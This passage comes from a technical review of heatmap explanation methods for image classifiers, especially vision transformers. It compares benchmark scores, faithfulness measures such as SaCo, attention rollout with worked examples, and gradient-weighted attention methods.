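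Six of the methods use gradients. Saliency is the plain gradient, and Input×Gradient multiplies it by the pixel values. SmoothGrad and VarGrad take the mean and the variance of the gradient over noisy copies of the image. Integrated gradients and GradientSHAP combine gradients from points between a reference image, such as a black one, and the real image. The class activation methods are Grad-CAM and its variant Grad-CAM++. Occlusion, RISE and LIME hide parts of the image. Attention rollout and AttnLRP, a form of relevance propagation, were run only on ViT-Base.

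The table gives Pointing Game scores for a selection of methods and backbones, with the average time per heatmap.

| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-Base | Swin | PVTv2 | EfficientViT-B2 | Time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 32 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 21 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.90 | 480 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.98 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.55 | 27 |
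| Grad-CAM++ | 0.97 | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.56 | 24 |
| Attention rollout | n/a | 0.64 | n/a | n/a | n/a | 41 |
| LIME | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 1,488 |
| Occlusion | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 11,011 |
| A random point | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 | – |

Nearly every method works on ResNet-50. On ViT-Base, the plain gradient, integrated gradients and attention rollout barely beat a random point, and Grad-CAM++ does worse than a random point. Grad-CAM works on the transformers with softmax attention but fails on EfficientViT. SmoothGrad has the best average rank across all eight backbones, although it has the highest score in this table only on PVTv2 and EfficientViT-B2, and by small margins.

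Occlusion takes about 500 times as long as SmoothGrad but does no better by this measure. The timings are reliable only as orders of magnitude, however. They show SmoothGrad as faster than Saliency, which is implausible because SmoothGrad computes the plain gradient repeatedly.

Stability also varied with the backbone. Grad-CAM++ had a Max-Sensitivity of 0.19 on ResNet-50 and 17.2 on ViT-Base, while VarGrad went from 0.6 to 73.5 on Swin. A few extreme images account for the high averages. When Nishankar and colleagues repeated the Grad-CAM++ test on 100 images, ViT-Base had a median of 2.0, a mean of 18.1 and a highest value of 523. The median is still about ten times that of ResNet-50, so the instability is real, but it is much smaller for a typical image.

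The scores also depended heavily on the software implementation. Plain Grad-CAM scored 1.94 on ViT-Base in the main experiment but 0.27 in the repeat, which used a different implementation. That gap is larger than most of the differences between methods.

### How far the rankings transfer

Nishankar and colleagues took the 11 methods that run on every backbone, ranked them on each backbone by Pointing Game score, and computed the Spearman correlation between the rankings for each pair of backbones. A correlation of 1 means the order is the same on both backbones, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. The average correlation was 0.35 (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.48), and the correlation between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 was 0.17. The researchers conclude that rankings transfer only weakly.

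Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) had reached a more optimistic conclusion in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*. They found that the rankings of explanation methods mostly carried over from one architecture to another, except for class activation methods and relevance propagation. They compared 17 methods on 20 measures, using two convolutional networks and one transformer for each type of data. For two-dimensional images, the transformer was DeiT, which has the same basic design as ViT.

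The two studies' results conflict less than they seem to. Excluding Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ from the August 2026 benchmark raises the average correlation in its published Pointing Game scores from 0.35 to about 0.60, and the correlation between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 from 0.17 to 0.87. So the failure to transfer, at least in localisation, comes largely from one family of methods, which Klein and colleagues had already singled out.

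Even 0.60 probably understates how well the remaining rankings transfer. Eight of the 11 methods score at least 0.92 on ResNet-50, so a handful of photographs can reorder them. Two different sets of photographs would not produce identical rankings even on a single backbone, so 0.60 should be compared with a ceiling below 1.

Still, a method can rank similarly on both architectures but perform much worse on the transformer. Integrated gradients is in the lower half of the table on both ResNet-50 and ViT-Base, but its score falls from 0.92 to 0.64, or from useful to nearly random. For someone choosing a method, that drop matters more than its rank. The optimistic result also has a narrow basis, because Klein and colleagues used no localisation measure, and DeiT keeps the fixed token grid and class token that hierarchical transformers lack.

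Results don't automatically carry over even from one convolutional network to another, so the contrast between convolutional networks and transformers may be too simple. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) examines how consistently a measure ranks explanation methods from one image to the next, on a scale where 1 means the same ranking every time. Consistency was 0.71 for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, but it stayed below 0.6 on every dataset for VGG11, an older convolutional network.

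The benchmark has limits that affect all of these figures. Nishankar and colleagues ran it with a single random seed. Their backbones range from about 9 million to 88 million parameters, and most designs appear only once, so the benchmark cannot separate the effects of architecture and size. They therefore claim only the direction of each failure, not its exact size. They also took the absolute value of every heatmap before scoring it, which treats evidence against a class like evidence for it.

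The number of images is also uncertain. *HiLRP*, by Nishankar and colleagues, whose team overlaps with the benchmark's, contains nearly the same Pointing Game table but gives the sample for the full grid as 100 images. One difference between the tables is GradientSHAP's score on EfficientViT-B1, which is 0.86 in the benchmark and 0.64 in *HiLRP*. With 100 images, a score near 0.6 has a margin of error of about 0.1 either way, and many of the gaps in the table would be too small to interpret.

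### When a poor heatmap scores well

A random point scores about 0.6 on the Pointing Game because the rectangles around the objects cover 59% of the average image. A score of 0.65 is therefore barely better than chance, and even a perfect score doesn't show that a heatmap stays on the object. Grad-CAM had perfect scores on Swin, MaxViT and MobileViTv2. Nishankar and colleagues also measured the share of each heatmap's total energy that fell inside the objects' exact outlines. Grad-CAM's shares on the three models were 0.51, 0.60 and 0.55, compared with 0.18 for a uniform heatmap.

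No method tested this way exceeded 0.60 on any backbone. VarGrad matched or beat Grad-CAM on five of the eight backbones, though Grad-CAM still looked clearly better on Swin and ViT-Base. VarGrad may have done well partly because variance is a squared quantity, which exaggerates peaks and so increases contrast. Grad-CAM on EfficientViT-B2 was the worst failure on both localisation measures, with only 0.27 of its energy on the object.

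In the *HiLRP* paper, Nishankar and colleagues used the same central blob as the heatmap for every photograph and model, and scored it on these large, centred objects. The blob reached the maximum score in the Pointing Game. It also beat every real method, including their own, on two stricter measures: average precision, which checks whether pixels on the object rank above background pixels, and the overlap between the heatmap's bright area and the object.

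A blob at the centre of the image is a useful control because it clearly doesn't explain the model. If a method fails to beat the blob on a given dataset, its result there is no evidence that it explains the model either. Nishankar and colleagues propose comparing the share of relevance that falls on the object with the share of the image the object covers. They also recommend using photographs with several objects or with objects away from the centre, where the blob should do badly.

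A fixed, centred blob would also do well on stability, because a heatmap that never changes has a Max-Sensitivity of zero, the best possible value. Stassin and colleagues confirmed this in 2023 with a centred blob of their own. Attention rollout has a milder form of this problem. It was the most stable method on ViT-Base, at 0.09, but its heatmaps were nearly flat. The randomised-weights test detects the blob, so the two tests are worth running together.

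Sparseness has a similar weakness. LIME scored highest on it and RISE lowest, but LIME gives one score to each patch of similar pixels, while gradient methods score every pixel separately. Nishankar and colleagues warn that this difference in resolution can account for the ranking, and they don't treat sparseness as a sign of quality.

Localisation measures miss some errors entirely. The values in a relevance propagation heatmap should add up to the class score. In the *HiLRP* paper, Nishankar and colleagues applied AttnLRP to PVTv2, which has layers that the method's rules do not cover, and the total fell to zero. AttnLRP still scored 0.80 on the Pointing Game.

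### Why Faithfulness Correlation failed

In the August 2026 benchmark, Faithfulness Correlation did not settle the questions that localisation leaves open. Its average was between −0.072 and 0.085 for every combination of method and backbone. Nishankar and colleagues used the Friedman test, which ranks the methods on each backbone and checks whether some consistently rank above others. The result was p = 0.57, so the rankings are consistent with chance.

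The Friedman test alone can't rule out that the measure separates methods well on each backbone but ranks them in a different order each time. The scores for single images make that unlikely. The researchers used 20 runs per image, and the scores had a standard deviation of about 0.23. Correlating 20 pairs of unrelated numbers gives the same standard deviation ($1/\sqrt{19} \approx 0.23$).

The test settings seem a likelier cause of the failure than the robustness of modern transformers. The *HiLRP* paper attributes the failure to these models being so robust that hiding an important region barely affects them. However, ResNet-50's averages were just as close to zero, and Faithfulness Correlation hides random pixels rather than important regions. It hid 224 pixels at a time, less than half a percent of the image. Hiding so few scattered pixels hardly affects any model, and each random set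 contains much the same mix of high and low scores, which leaves almost nothing to correlate. Nishankar and colleagues restrict their conclusion to these settings in the benchmark.

The averages are also more consistent with the smaller sample. If each image contributes noise of 0.23, an average over 1,000 images should typically be within about 0.007 of zero. The published averages are typically about 0.03 from zero, roughly what 50 to 100 images would give.

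Faithfulness Estimate did a little better but was hard to interpret. Grad-CAM scored 0.229 on ResNet-50 and −0.093 on MaxViT. The test for differences between methods gave p = 0.011, or 0.055 after correction for testing five measures. With only eight backbones, this result doesn't settle whether the methods differ on this measure.

### Whether the measures agree with one another

Measures that all capture faithfulness should rank explanation methods in roughly the same order. Stassin and colleagues checked this on ViT-Base with 2,000 ImageNet photographs and 14 measures, six of them for faithfulness. Only two of the 14 gave matching rankings, and they were the maximum and the average of the same sensitivity test. Faithfulness Correlation was uninformative in this study, as it was in the later benchmark, because its average scores for all the real methods were within 0.029 of each other.

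One of their comparisons needs caution because they treat a large area under the curve as good for pixel flipping but a small one as good for selectivity, which removes square patches instead of single pixels. Both tests remove the most important parts first, so a small area should be good in both. Reading one of them the wrong way round would make the tests appear to disagree when they agree. This possible mistake affects only one measure and does not change the general result.

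Klein and colleagues found the same pattern with more measures. For four methods, including occlusion, measures of the same property agreed better than random rankings would in only about 27% of cases. On images, for example, a method that combines attention with relevance propagation ranked first of 17 on three of the 11 faithfulness measures and last on another. A researcher who picked one of these measures in good faith could report the method as the best or the worst of the 17, depending on the choice.

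Robustness rankings also depend on the measure used. Klein and colleagues recommend GradientSHAP, which they call Expected Gradients, as a starting point. It ranked first on three of their six robustness measures but seventh on Max-Sensitivity. It was among the least robust methods in the August 2026 benchmark, which measured robustness only with Max-Sensitivity.

Researchers commonly respond by reporting several measures. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends also reporting where the measures disagree, citing Tomsett and colleagues' finding that faithfulness measures correlate only weakly. Averaging the measures is riskier because it hides these disagreements. Stassin and colleagues consider such averages unfounded, since the measures use different scales and evidently capture different things. Klein and colleagues average ranks instead of scores and publish the spread alongside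 the average, so readers can at least see when the average means little.

### SaCo, a measure made for vision transformers

Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations*, attributed part of the problem to deletion being cumulative. By the time the test removes the pixels rated least important, it has already removed all the others, so it can't measure what those pixels contributed on their own. Deletion also uses only the order of the scores, so a heatmap that rates one region slightly above another gets the same result as one that rates it a hundred times higher.

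Their alternative, the Salience-guided Faithfulness Coefficient (SaCo), sorts the pixels by score and divides them into $K$ groups of equal size, usually ten. It then replaces one group at a time with the image's mean value, leaving the rest of the image intact. Let $s_i$ be the total heatmap score of group $i$, with group 1 the highest, and let $d_i$ be the drop in the model's probability for its predicted class when only that group is missing. Then

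$$\text{SaCo} = \frac{\sum_{i<j} \sigma_{ij}\,(s_i - s_j)}{\sum_{i<j} (s_i - s_j)}, \qquad \sigma_{ij} = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } d_i \ge d_j \\ -1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Suppose three groups have scores of 6, 3 and 1, and removing them lowers the probability by 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2. Groups 1 and 2 are in the right order, which adds the difference between their scores, 3. Groups 1 and 3 are also in the right order, which adds 5. Groups 2 and 3 are in the wrong order, which subtracts 2. SaCo is (3 + 5 − 2)/(3 + 5 + 2) = 0.6. The worst possible value is −1, and a random heatmap averages zero.

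Wu and colleagues tested ten methods on three standard vision transformers. On the older measures, a random heatmap performed about as well as several published methods and sometimes better. Rankings also depended on the order in which pixels were removed, with integrated gradients ranking first when the most important pixels were removed first but last when removal started with the least important. The SaCo measure gave random heatmaps a score near zero on all three datasets.

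The real methods did not score very highly either. With ten groups on ImageNet, the best score was 0.46, from a method that combines attention with gradients. Grad-CAM scored 0.11, although it was the best localiser on ViT-Base in the August 2026 benchmark. The two studies used different models and implementations, so this comparison is loose, but it illustrates how far localisation and faithfulness can diverge.

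SaCo's ranking of explanation methods depends on the number of groups, which Wu and colleagues leave to the user. Partial LRP, a relevance method, beat the attention method ATTCAT by 0.46 to 0.32 with five groups but lost by 0.23 to 0.36 with twenty. SaCo's rankings also correlate only weakly with those of older measures, at about 0.2. Wu and colleagues see this as evidence that SaCo captures something the others miss. Since no ground truth exists, the correlation alone cannot show that SaCo captures faithfulness, though its handling of random heatmaps is a point in its favour.

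### Hidden pixels and unfamiliar images

Almost all these faithfulness measures share a deeper problem. They hide a pixel by replacing it with another value, which the model still processes as part of the image. A photograph full of black specks is unlike anything in the training data, so a drop in the model's score may be due to the missing evidence or to the strangeness of the image.

An example from Wu and colleagues shows how strong this effect can be. They compared two real explanation methods with a random heatmap on a ViT-Base prediction for a photograph of a linnet, a small finch. Deleting the 30% of pixels that each heatmap ranked highest lowered the model's probability for "linnet" by more than 0.9 in all three cases, so the random heatmap got a high score along with the two real ones.

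The fill used to replace removed pixels can also affect the results. Stassin and colleagues repeated six faithfulness measures on ResNet-50 with black, white, random and uniform fills. For pixel flipping, the rankings of methods under two different fills sometimes correlated at less than 0.2. Selectivity was the exception, with correlations above 0.85 throughout, perhaps because removing whole patches disrupts an image's fine texture less than removing scattered pixels. They also included a random heatmap, an edge detector and a centred blob in the comparison, and none of the measures consistently ranked all three near the bottom.

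SaCo reduces the problem by altering only a tenth of the image at a time, but it still paints over pixels. A standard ViT can process any number of tokens, so patches can be removed instead. One explanation method, described by Stassin and colleagues, drops tokens after the model has added their position vectors and before the first attention step. The dropped patches then have no influence, and no replacement colour is needed. A faithfulness test could do the same, although the model would still receive fewer tokens than it did in training. The method is also harder to apply to hierarchical transformers, which need a complete grid to merge neighbouring tokens.

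In the *HiLRP* paper, Nishankar and colleagues propose comparing heatmaps with Shapley values, which have a firm mathematical basis. These values divide the class score among image segments according to each segment's average effect when segments are added in many different orders, rather than in one fixed sequence. On Swin, Grad-CAM's rank correlation with the Shapley values was 0.52, compared with 0.31 for SmoothGrad and 0.21 for Saliency. On EfficientViT-B2, where Grad-CAM also localised poorly, its correlation fell to 0.08.

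Those figures come from 50 images, with a margin of error of about 0.06. The team's own method had the highest correlation on all three backbones, although its lead over Grad-CAM on Swin and PVTv2 was too small to distinguish from noise. Shapley values also have the problem of unfamiliar images, because calculating them requires running the model on images with segments hidden. They are a useful and more principled summary of the model's behaviour on these damaged images, but they are not ground truth.

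Synthetic images come closer to providing a ground truth for explanations. FunnyBirds, a dataset from 2023, consists of computer-generated birds assembled from parts. Researchers can render the same bird without its beak instead of painting over the beak, and the change in the model's score shows how much the beak mattered. A heatmap should then assign the beak a matching share of importance. Nishankar and colleagues name FunnyBirds as a next step for their benchmark, which uses photographs that don't allow this check.

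A model that classifies simple rendered birds may compute its answer quite differently from one trained on photographs, so a method that explains the first model correctly may still fail on the second. As a compromise, Kauffmann and colleagues added one known feature, a logo, to real photographs and measured its effect on accuracy. This kind of experiment can only show whether a heatmap is right about the logo, not about the rest of the image.

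## Explanations read from attention weights

A standard vision transformer computes attention weights when it classifies an image, so making a heatmap from them takes almost no extra computation. The weights are never negative, they add up to one, and each seems to belong to a particular patch. People understandably took the weights for a ready-made explanation.

### The last layer's attention

The classifier reads only the class token, and the final attention layer is the last place where the patches can affect that token. In that layer, one row of each head's attention matrix holds the weights the class token gives to every token, including itself. In ViT-Base, averaging this row over the 12 heads, dropping the class token's weight on itself and arranging the other 196 weights in a 14 by 14 grid produces a heatmap. This requires no gradients or further runs of the model.

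These maps became popular largely because of DINO, a 2021 method for training vision transformers without labels or annotated object locations. *Class-Discriminative Attention Maps for Vision Transformers* (Brocki, Binda and Chung, 2023) describes DINO's attention maps as separating objects from the background with very little noise, often with different heads attending to different parts of the scene.

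Attention maps can locate an object without showing how the classifier reached its answer. Brocki and colleagues fine-tuned a DINO model to label lung nodules in CT scans as benign or malignant. The attention maps almost always highlighted the nodule, whichever label applied. They would show a doctor that the model had found the nodule, but not what made it look malignant.

The last layer's weights also apply to tokens rather than patches. By the twelfth layer, a token has already taken in information from other tokens eleven times, so a high weight on it may have little to do with the pixels of its own patch.

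### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, developed attention rollout for language models to trace attention back to the input. For each layer, they average the attention matrices of all heads into one matrix $W$. To account for the residual connection, they treat the new tokens as $(W + I)$ times the old ones, where $I$ is the identity matrix. Halving the sum makes each row add up to one again:

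$$\hat{A}_l = 0.5\,W_l + 0.5\,I, \qquad R = \hat{A}_L\,\hat{A}_{L-1} \cdots \hat{A}_1.$$

The class token's row of $R$ is the heatmap. Each entry is the total weight of all paths by which information could have travelled from a patch to the class token, where a path's weight is the product of the weights along it.

A model with two layers and three tokens (the class token, patch A and patch B) shows how this can change the answer. Suppose the attention matrices, with rows and columns in that order, are

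$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & 0.6 & 0.2 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & 0.2 & 0.6 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

In the last layer, the class token puts 0.6 on B and 0.2 on A, so the raw attention map favours B. Mixing in the identity turns the class token's row of layer 2 into (0.6, 0.1, 0.3), and the rows of layer 1 into (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0.25, 0.75). Multiplying gives

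$$\text{A: } 0.6 \times 0.3 + 0.1 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 0.25 = 0.355,$$
$$\text{B: } 0.6 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0 + 0.3 \times 0.75 = 0.285.$$

The remaining 0.36 goes to the class token's own starting value. Rollout scores A higher than B because the class token had already taken in a lot of A in layer 1, and because B's token was partly made of A when the class token attended to it.

Abnar and Zuidema tested the idea on a six-layer text model that predicts whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with a placeholder and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed. Over 2,000 sentences, the average rank correlation with these changes was 0.29 for last-layer attention and 0.71 for rollout through all six layers. However, the raw attention of the first layer reached 0.69, so most of the gain was available without tracing attention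 through the layers. They also tested a larger pretrained model that classified the sentiment of sentences, this time comparing the scores with gradients. Every version of attention correlated only weakly with the gradients, at between 0.08 and 0.14.

They also proposed attention flow, which treats the weights as capacities of pipes and calculates how much could flow from each input token to the class token. The smallest weight on a path limits its flow, whereas rollout multiplies the weights. In the example above, the flow is 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.25 = 0.65 for A and 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4 for B, so this method also favours A. Flow did about as well as rollout in the verb test, but its computation grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, which makes it very demanding with 197 tokens. Chefer, Gur and Wolf left it out of the experiments in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*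 (2020) for that reason, and most later comparisons have also omitted it.

### What rollout leaves out

The rollout formula does not depend on the class being explained, so if a photograph contains a dog and a cat, the maps for "dog" and "cat" are identical. Brocki and colleagues measured the same defect in last-layer attention, using 1,000 photographs that each contained several labelled objects. They tested how much worse a heatmap predicted the model's behaviour when it was made for the wrong object's class. The difference was zero for attention maps, because they are the same for every class.

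Rollout also counts how much of a token the model mixes in, but not what the token contains. Attention multiplies each weight by a value vector, so a large weight on a vector close to zero contributes almost nothing. Kobayashi and colleagues therefore measure the length of the weighted vector in *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020). A token with weight 0.6 and a vector of length 1 counts for 0.6, while one with weight 0.2 and a vector of length 10 counts for 2. This is a better measure of how much each token contributes, but it can't show whether the contribution raised or lowered the score for a class.

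Averaging the heads makes that last problem worse. One head might pick up stripes that support "zebra" while another picks up a saddle that counts against it. Both heads have positive weights, so the saddle shows up in the average as evidence for "zebra". GMAR, a 2025 method, uses gradients to give more weight to the heads that matter for the class before running rollout. In later tests by its own developers, it scored almost exactly the same as plain rollout, which suggests that one weight per head is too coarse.

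The calculation also leaves out the final classifier and the small network that follows attention in each layer. It assumes an equal split between attention and the residual connection, which gives attention far too much weight if it adds only a short vector to a long token vector.

Rollout can't be applied to hierarchical and linear-attention models because they have no class-token matrix to read. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) still presents attention maps for Swin and PVT, made by averaging over all queries and heads to show how much attention each token receives from the others. These maps are useful for inspecting a single layer, but they don't trace attention back to the input.

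### Is attention an explanation at all?

Researchers in language processing debated whether attention weights explain predictions before vision transformers existed. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied recurrent networks that read a text word by word and then combine the results with one attention layer. They reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, it should agree with other measures of importance, and changing the attention weights should change the prediction.

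Jain and Wallace found that attention weights often disagreed with gradients, and that changing the weights often had little effect on the output. The average rank correlation between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across their datasets. For a negative film review, the model put much of its attention on the word "waste", which seems a sensible reason for the verdict. But a different set of weights, which emphasised "was", produced practically the same output. Shuffling the original weights changed the output by a median of 0.006.

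Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the swapping of attention weights. A trained model learns the components that compute its attention together with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace broke that link by searching for new attention weights separately for each text, which doesn't show that any trained model would produce them. Finding a second explanation also doesn't make the first one false, and Wiegreffe and Pinter regard attention as *an* explanation, not necessarily the only one.

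They also pointed out that some of the datasets hardly needed attention. On one news dataset, fixing all weights at the same value lowered the F1 score (a measure of accuracy) only from 0.964 to 0.960, so it is unsurprising that changing the weights there had little effect. For the datasets where attention mattered more, they passed the weights to a simpler network that processed each word separately. On hospital records of possible diabetes patients, this network scored 0.753 with the original model's weights, 0.404 with equal weights, and 0.503 with weights from a model they had trained to make similar predictions with different weights. The original weights therefore carried information about which words mattered. On anaemia records, however, the alternative weights did as well as the originals.

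The two papers are compatible on the point that matters most for heatmaps, which is that attention in a trained model is not arbitrary but can still rank the inputs poorly by their influence on the output. Jain and Wallace also found that the correlation between attention and gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84 when they replaced the recurrent network with a simple one that processed each word separately. Attention was a decent guide as long as each vector still represented its own word. Vision transformers mix their tokens in every layer, so they resemble the recurrent case much more closely.

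### Weighting attention by class gradients

Most repairs combine each attention weight with the gradient of the class score. For a class score $f_c$ and a weight $A_{ij}$, the gradient $\partial f_c / \partial A_{ij}$ measures how fast the score would rise if token $i$ took slightly more from token $j$. In a single head, token $i$ receives $o_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$, where $v_j$ is the value vector of token $j$, so

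$$\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial A_{ij}} = \frac{\partial f_c}{\partial o_i} \cdot v_j.$$

Using the gradient accounts for the class, the value vector and the sign of the effect, which addresses most of the faults above. However, the gradient at one point may not describe the effect of larger changes.

Chefer, Gur and Wolf published a generic method of this kind in 2021, separate from their relevance-based method, which uses propagation rules. The generic method multiplies each attention matrix entry by entry with its gradient, $A \odot \partial f_c / \partial A$, and accumulates the products layer by layer. Brocki and colleagues tested it by blurring pixels in order of importance, once starting with the most important and once with the least, and measuring the area between the two curves of the class score. A higher score is better. On the photographs with several objects, the generic method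 scored 643 and last-layer attention scored 393. Using the map for the wrong object lowered the generic method's score by 293 points, whereas a map that ignored the class would have lost nothing. The same change lowered Grad-CAM's score by 681 points, so the generic method still drew rather similar maps for different objects.

Brocki and colleagues' own method, CDAM, multiplies the tokens that enter the last attention layer by their gradients:

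$$S_{i,c} = \sum_j T_{ij}\,\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial T_{ij}},$$

where $T_{ij}$ is the $j$-th number in token $i$. It scored 632 on the blurring test and lost 739 with the wrong class. By design, it explains only the last layer and the classifier.

Leem and Seo (2024), in *Attention Guided CAM*, were more concerned with bright spots that attention maps often have in plain background. They blame the softmax, which exaggerates the largest values. Raw scores of 2, 4 and 8, for instance, become 0.002, 0.018 and 0.980. For the heatmap only, they replace the softmax with a sigmoid, which turns the same scores into 0.88, 0.98 and 1.00. The model's own computation stays as it was. With $G$ for the sigmoid, $s_h^k$ for the class token's raw scores in head $h$ of layer $k$, and $\alpha_h^{k,c}$ for the gradient that reaches this row along the residual connections, the map for class $c$ is

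$$L^c = \sum_k \sum_h G(s_h^k) \odot \text{ReLU}(\alpha_h^{k,c}).$$

The ReLU drops negative gradients, so evidence against the class disappears from the map. As the example suggests, the sigmoid can flatten large scores almost completely, and the gradients then largely determine the map. The method adds the layers instead of multiplying them, which avoids rollout's long chains of products.

LeGrad, published in 2025, computes gradients with respect to the attention maps and aggregates them across layers, according to Jo, Jang and Park (2026) in *Decision-Aware Attention Propagation for Vision Transformer Explainability*.

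Jo and colleagues' own proposal, from April 2026, keeps rollout but steers it. They first compute a Grad-CAM map for the predicted class and rescale it so that the least important patch gets 0 and the most important gets 1. These values, with a fixed 1 for the class token, form a vector $d$. In each layer, they change the attention matrix with the identity added, $\tilde{A} = W + I$, to

$$T_{ij} = \frac{\tilde{A}_{ij}\,d_i\,d_j}{\sum_k \tilde{A}_{ik}\,d_i\,d_k},$$

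and then multiply the layers together as usual. The factor $d_i$ appears in every term of its row and cancels, as they acknowledge, so only $d_j$ has any effect. In practice, the method is rollout in which patches that Grad-CAM considers irrelevant can pass on little or nothing.

The table shows results that Jo and colleagues report for 800 ImageNet photographs. Class sensitivity is based on the rank correlation between the maps for the predicted class and for the runner-up, and 0 means identical rankings. (The formula they print, $1 - \rho/2$, would give 0.5 for identical maps. Their figures fit $(1-\rho)/2$.)

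| Method | ViT-Base: deletion (lower is better) | ViT-Base: insertion (higher is better) | ViT-Base: class sensitivity | ViT-Large: deletion | ViT-Large: insertion | ViT-Large: class sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.397 | 0.654 | 0.000 | 0.564 | 0.694 | 0.000 |
| GMAR | 0.396 | 0.653 | 0.000 | 0.565 | 0.686 | 0.000 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.248 | 0.748 | 0.262 | 0.383 | 0.795 | 0.355 |
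| CDAM | 0.484 | 0.745 | 0.303 | 0.728 | 0.659 | 0.214 |
| Attention Guided CAM | 0.235 | 0.759 | 0.110 | 0.379 | 0.794 | 0.126 |
| LeGrad | 0.242 | 0.754 | 0.146 | 0.343 | 0.805 | 0.132 |
| Decision-Aware Attention Propagation | 0.249 | 0.755 | 0.259 | 0.398 | 0.798 | 0.355 |

Class gradients clearly help. Apart from CDAM, every method that uses them for more than weighting whole heads beats rollout by a wide margin on both deletion and insertion. The differences among those methods are small. On both tests, Attention Guided CAM is slightly ahead of the new method on ViT-Base, and LeGrad is ahead of it on ViT-Large. On ViT-Tiny, the smallest model, the new method did worse than plain rollout. These figures don't match the abstract's claim that the new method consistently outperforms existing baselines.

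An ablation also suggests that most of the benefit comes from Grad-CAM. When Jo and colleagues ran ordinary rollout and multiplied the result by the Grad-CAM map at the end, class sensitivity on ViT-Base was 0.252, compared with 0.259 for the full method. With both methods, keeping only the top tenth of patches preserved about 63% of the model's confidence. Steering every layer made the maps more concentrated and the intermediate layers more like the final map, but neither property makes a heatmap more faithful.

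High class sensitivity does not prove quality either, since two unrelated random maps would score about 0.5. CDAM, which did well in Brocki and colleagues' experiments, has the worst deletion scores in the table. The two teams used different backbones and tests, so it is unclear which difference explains the conflicting results.

### Why the early layers add noise

Adding layers instead of multiplying them raises the question of which layers to include. *SkipPLUS* (Mehri, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2024) examined this with DecompX, a method from language processing that splits every token into the parts that came from each input token and follows those parts to the output. DecompX produced noisy heatmaps when it started at the first layer of a vision transformer and much better ones when it started later, but the best starting layer was hard to choose in advance.

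They therefore ran the method from many starting points and added the maps. If $E$ is the explanation method, $f_l$ the part of the model from layer $l$ onwards and $x_l$ the tokens that enter it, the combined map is

$$\sum_{l=m}^{L-1} E(f_l)(x_l).$$

They call this PLUS when $m = 0$ and SkipPLUS when $m$ is half the depth, so SkipPLUS uses only the last six layers of a 12-layer model. They dropped the early layers one at a time and found two good places to start, the first layer and the middle.

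In tests on two ImageNet models and one for bone X-rays, DecompX with SkipPLUS was the best of the many methods compared on every measure of deletion, insertion and object overlap except insertion on EVA Large, the largest of the three models, where it was close to the best. The tests removed patches from the input instead of painting over them, which makes the result more credible than most. Random heatmaps still did well on insertion because these models can recognise an object from a few scattered patches. The deletion results are therefore more informative.

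Rollout has a related problem when applied to other kinds of layer maps. Multiplying many small numbers can bring the result close to zero, and one such combination produced nearly blank heatmaps on ViT-Base that scored worse than random ones. Plain attention rollout can't shrink to zero this way because its rows always add up to one, though it can become very flat.

In *ViTmiX*, Hogea, Onchis and colleagues (2024) also left out the first layer when they ran rollout on photographs from Pascal VOC, a standard collection with object outlines. This version overlapped best with the objects among the four individual methods they tried, at 46.5%, although they describe rollout maps as visually noisy. The result is surprising because rollout barely beat a random point in the August 2026 benchmark. The team kept only photographs that the model classified with over 85% confidence, which may have made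 the task easier.

A map that starts in the middle layers assigns importance to tokens at that depth, then draws that importance at the positions of the tokens' original patches. This assumes that each token still mostly represents its own patch, which rollout was invented to avoid assuming. The better scores suggest that, in these models, tracing through the early layers introduces larger errors than ignoring them. They do not mean that the early layers are unimportant to the model.

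### Artefact tokens and registers

The assumption sometimes fails badly for a few tokens. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found isolated bright spots in empty background in the attention maps of DINOv2, DINO's successor. In the largest DINOv2 model, most output tokens had a norm (vector length) below 100, but about 2% had norms above 150, often around ten times the usual size. These tokens emerged around layer 15 of 40, and only after a third of the training. They sat on patches that looked almost the same as their neighbours, such as patches of plain sky.

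Darcet and colleagues trained linear classifiers on single tokens to find out what information the tokens contained. The classifiers predicted a token's position in the image with 41.7% accuracy from ordinary tokens and 22.8% from large ones. Large tokens were far better for identifying the subject of the whole photograph. For example, classifiers identified the model of an aircraft with 79.1% accuracy from a single large token, compared with 17.1% from an ordinary one. Darcet and colleagues conclude that the model learns to recognise patches with little useful content and reuses their tokens to store information about the whole image.

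This is worse for a heatmap than ordinary noise, because if the class token attends strongly to a token over empty sky, it is probably collecting a summary of the entire image, yet the heatmap marks the sky as important.

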